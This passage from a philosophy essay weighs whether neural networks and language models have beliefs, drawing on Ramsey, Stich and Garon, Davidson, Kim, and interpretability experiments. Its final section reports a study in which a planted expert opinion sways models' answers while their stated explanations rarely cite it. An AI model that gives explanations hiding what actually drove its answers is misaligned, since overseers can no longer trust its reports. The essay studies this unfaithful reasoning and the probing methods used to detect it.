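Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that human memory works like this. They point out that people who are sure we have beliefs could use the argument in reverse, to show that our memories are not like these networks.

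### Looking for the separate states

Line 2 may be false even of Network A. Ramsey and colleagues admit that the network might store each sentence separately in some way nobody has noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. They think their critics should have to show that this is likely.

Several people suggested to Ramsey, Stich and Garon that the belief that dogs have fur could be the pattern of activity in the network's four hidden units when it processes that sentence. The three philosophers reply that beliefs last too long for this. Most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has a given pattern of activity only while it is processing the relevant sentence.

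Others suggested the belief could be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that this disposition is not separate from the network's other dispositions, because they all depend on the same weights. So nothing in the network would correspond to Clouseau using his belief about the train but not his belief about the hotel.

Larger networks look less like Network A. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found features for Texas, which then contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". In the addition study, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in quite different tasks, such as filling in the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first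 volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

These states are active only on some occasions, and researchers can change one and observe a specific effect. They are much closer to what Ramsey and colleagues were looking for, and to the single cause behind several inferences that Davies required. But the states are temporary activations, and most seem to stand for concepts or steps in a calculation, not complete propositions such as "Dogs have fur". The researchers also grouped similar features by hand, so a "Texas" state may be less unified than its label suggests. Line 2 is doubtful for language models, but nobody has shown that they store each belief separately.

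Line 1 has critics too. Egan points out that quantum physics does not support our everyday idea of solid objects, but nobody infers that there are no tables. Similarly, a theory of networks could fail to support everyday psychology without showing that it is false. This is right, but Ramsey and colleagues think that the theory conflicts with everyday psychology. To answer them, a critic has to deny that everyday psychology makes the claim in line 1.

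Bogdan (2015) denies that beliefs must be inner causes. He thinks that talking about beliefs is a social practice through which we gather and share information about one another, and that it implies nothing definite about how the mind is built. This is easy to accept when we say that Alice believes her assistant is at the office, but harder when we say that she went there to see him and not to send e-mail, because we then seem to be talking about what happened inside her.

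### Events without separate parts

Anomalous monism seems to offer a simple answer to Ramsey and colleagues. Davidson's derivation covers events, not standing beliefs, and an event such as Maria's noticing the rain could involve her whole brain. The networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no physical feature, but Davidson never expected them to.

On this view, the spread of information across all its weights would not be enough to show that Network A lacks beliefs. It might still lack them because it only accepts or rejects sentences about animals, and Davidson would not think this enough for understanding those sentences.

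Critics had argued that beliefs and desires cannot cause anything because they are states, not events. In the 1963 paper, Davidson replied that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He accepted that there must also have been an event, but thought that we can usually find one. For example, a desire may begin at a particular moment, or a driver may signal because he has just noticed his turn coming up. Sometimes we do not know what the event was, just as we may not know what event made the bridge collapse, but we are sure that there was one.

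So Davidson's view does not require a separate part of Alice's brain for each of her wishes. If she remembered over breakfast that her assistant would be in, and did not think about e-mail, this difference in events could explain why one wish was active and the other was not.

The answer works less well if Alice thinks about her assistant and about e-mail at once. Suppose her brain is like Network A, so that each thought involves the whole of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to hold that events are identical if they occupy the same place at the same time. Alice's two thoughts would then be one event. If that event caused her to go to the office, it would make no sense to say that only one of the thoughts did.

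Davidson's earlier view was that events are identical if they have the same causes and effects. On that view, the two thoughts could be different events only if they differed in their causes or effects. We would still need a difference in the causal process to make it true that Alice went because of her assistant.

Davidson could accept that Alice may have gone for both reasons, or that nothing may determine which it was, but he could not say this about every action. In 1963 he argued that reasons must be causes because someone can have several reasons and act on only one. If nothing inside a thinker ever made the difference between a reason it acted on and one it merely had, his account would imply that it never acts on one of its reasons rather than another.

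Davidson's reply to Ramsey and colleagues is therefore good but limited. A system can have beliefs without storing them separately. But to act on one belief and not another, it must sometimes process them differently, and researchers can look for this difference.

### Kim's charge of causal idleness

Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, writes that some major problems in Davidson's philosophy of mind and action begin in Davidson's 1963 paper. Many critics think Davidson's later view makes mental properties causally irrelevant. In his argument for monism, the strict law that covers Alice's decision and her movements refers only to physical features. Jaegwon Kim and others concluded that the decision causes her movements because of its physical features, and that its being a decision makes no difference.

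Ernest Sosa gave the example of a loud gunshot that kills someone. The shot caused the death, but its loudness did not, since a silenced shot would have been just as deadly. Kim argued that in Davidson's theory mental properties are like the loudness, because we could redistribute them among events however we liked, or remove them altogether, without changing which events caused which.

Davidson can point out that he starts by assuming that mental events cause physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this does not answer every version of the objection. Kim can agree that the event that was Alice's decision moved her and still ask whether it matters that the event was a decision.

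In *Thinking Causes* (1993), Davidson replied that this question rests on a misunderstanding of causation. He held that one event causes another however we describe them. Calling the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause", he observed, did not change its consequences. He therefore saw no sense in saying that an event causes something *because of* its mental or physical properties.

This reply is consistent with everything Davidson had said about causes and descriptions, but it is hard to accept in full. We understand what Sosa means when he says that the loudness of the shot did not matter. Davidson could treat this as a point about explanation, and say that mentioning the loudness does not help anyone understand the death. He could then say that mentioning Alice's decision does help us understand her movements, and that hedged laws are enough for this. His answer would then depend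 on how well mental descriptions explain actions, and not only on the claim that events are causes.

Davidson also appealed to supervenience. If two events differ mentally, they must differ physically, and the physical difference may affect what they cause. In that sense, he argued, mental properties do make a difference.

Kim and other critics thought this was too weak, and the gunshot example suggests why. Two shots that differ in loudness must also differ physically, but this does not show that loudness kills. The identical programs in the greenhouse and the museum raise the same problem. Their surroundings differ physically, as supervenience requires, but once the number 71 arrives, each program prints its warning in the same way. Whether the number is about heat or crowding does not seem to affect the printing.

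It does help to explain why the number was 71. Someone who asks why the program printed a warning on Tuesday afternoon would learn more from the fact that the greenhouse was hot than from a list of the program's steps. Davidson needs something like this to be true of beliefs. Describing an event as a belief has to pick out a pattern that the physical details would not reveal.

Anthropic's later study gives an example of such a pattern. The researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". Anthropic reports that the answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Someone who knew what the pattern stood for could have predicted all four changes without knowing any of the numbers. Kim could reply that the numbers alone caused the new answers, since the researchers changed the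 answers by changing the numbers. He and Davidson would expect the same result from any such experiment, so experiments on networks will not settle their disagreement.

Kim's objection applies to people as well as machines. If strict physical laws make beliefs causally irrelevant in a network, they do the same to beliefs in people, and probably to the properties that geologists and biologists study. Accepting the objection would be a reason to reject Davidson's theory, but not to deny that a language model has beliefs while allowing that people do.

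### Finding out which reason a model acted on

An experiment with a known cause shows that the reason behind a model's answer can be hard to find. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Across 2,116 questions, this made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. But when the models had to explain their choices, three of the four tested gave the expert's opinion as a reason for at most 1.8% of questions, and the fourth for 6.4%.

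Comparing the models' answers with and without the sentence about the expert was enough to show that it affected them, without looking inside the models. But Eftekharizadeh also wanted to know whether the expert's choice influenced the models' explanations without appearing in them. The text alone could not show this, because an explanation that doesn't mention the expert may or may not have been influenced by the expert's choice.

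So Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to the answer the expert had chosen. In the strongest case, the direction identified this answer very accurately, and changing the activations along it clearly changed what the model was likely to write. This effect is weaker evidence than it seems that the explanation depended on the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh used the same procedure with scrambled labels to find another direction, which had nothing to do with the answer the expert had chosen, and changing the activations along it produced 61% to 76% of the same effect.

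A state can therefore contain information about something, and affect the output when researchers change it, even though that information does not cause most of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests had not shown a connection between the models' explanations and the expert, not that the two were independent. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the researchers' changes to its activations differed in size, which makes the result hard to interpret.

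Suppose a model chooses answer C and says it did so because of the facts in the question. A better study then shows, with suitable controls, that the model's internal state representing those facts had no effect on the answer, and that a state representing the expert's opinion produced the answer instead. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes could still say the facts were the model's reason, if that made the best sense of everything else it said and did. For them, the study would explain only how the model produced the letter C.

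Davidson would have to take the finding more seriously. If we already had grounds from interpretation to treat the two states as the model's view of the facts and its trust in the expert, the study would show that the model acted on its trust and was wrong about its reason for acting. This would not be evidence against the model having beliefs, because the explanation would include two of them.

The researchers might instead find that no change to the model's activations separated its use of the facts from its use of the expert's opinion. If this were due to the model and not to the researchers' tools, Ramsey and colleagues would take it as evidence that the model had no beliefs. Davidson could say that it had both beliefs but that there was no answer to which one it had acted on. If the researchers found the same thing for everything the model did, he could still interpret it as having beliefs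 but could no longer say that it acted on some and not others.
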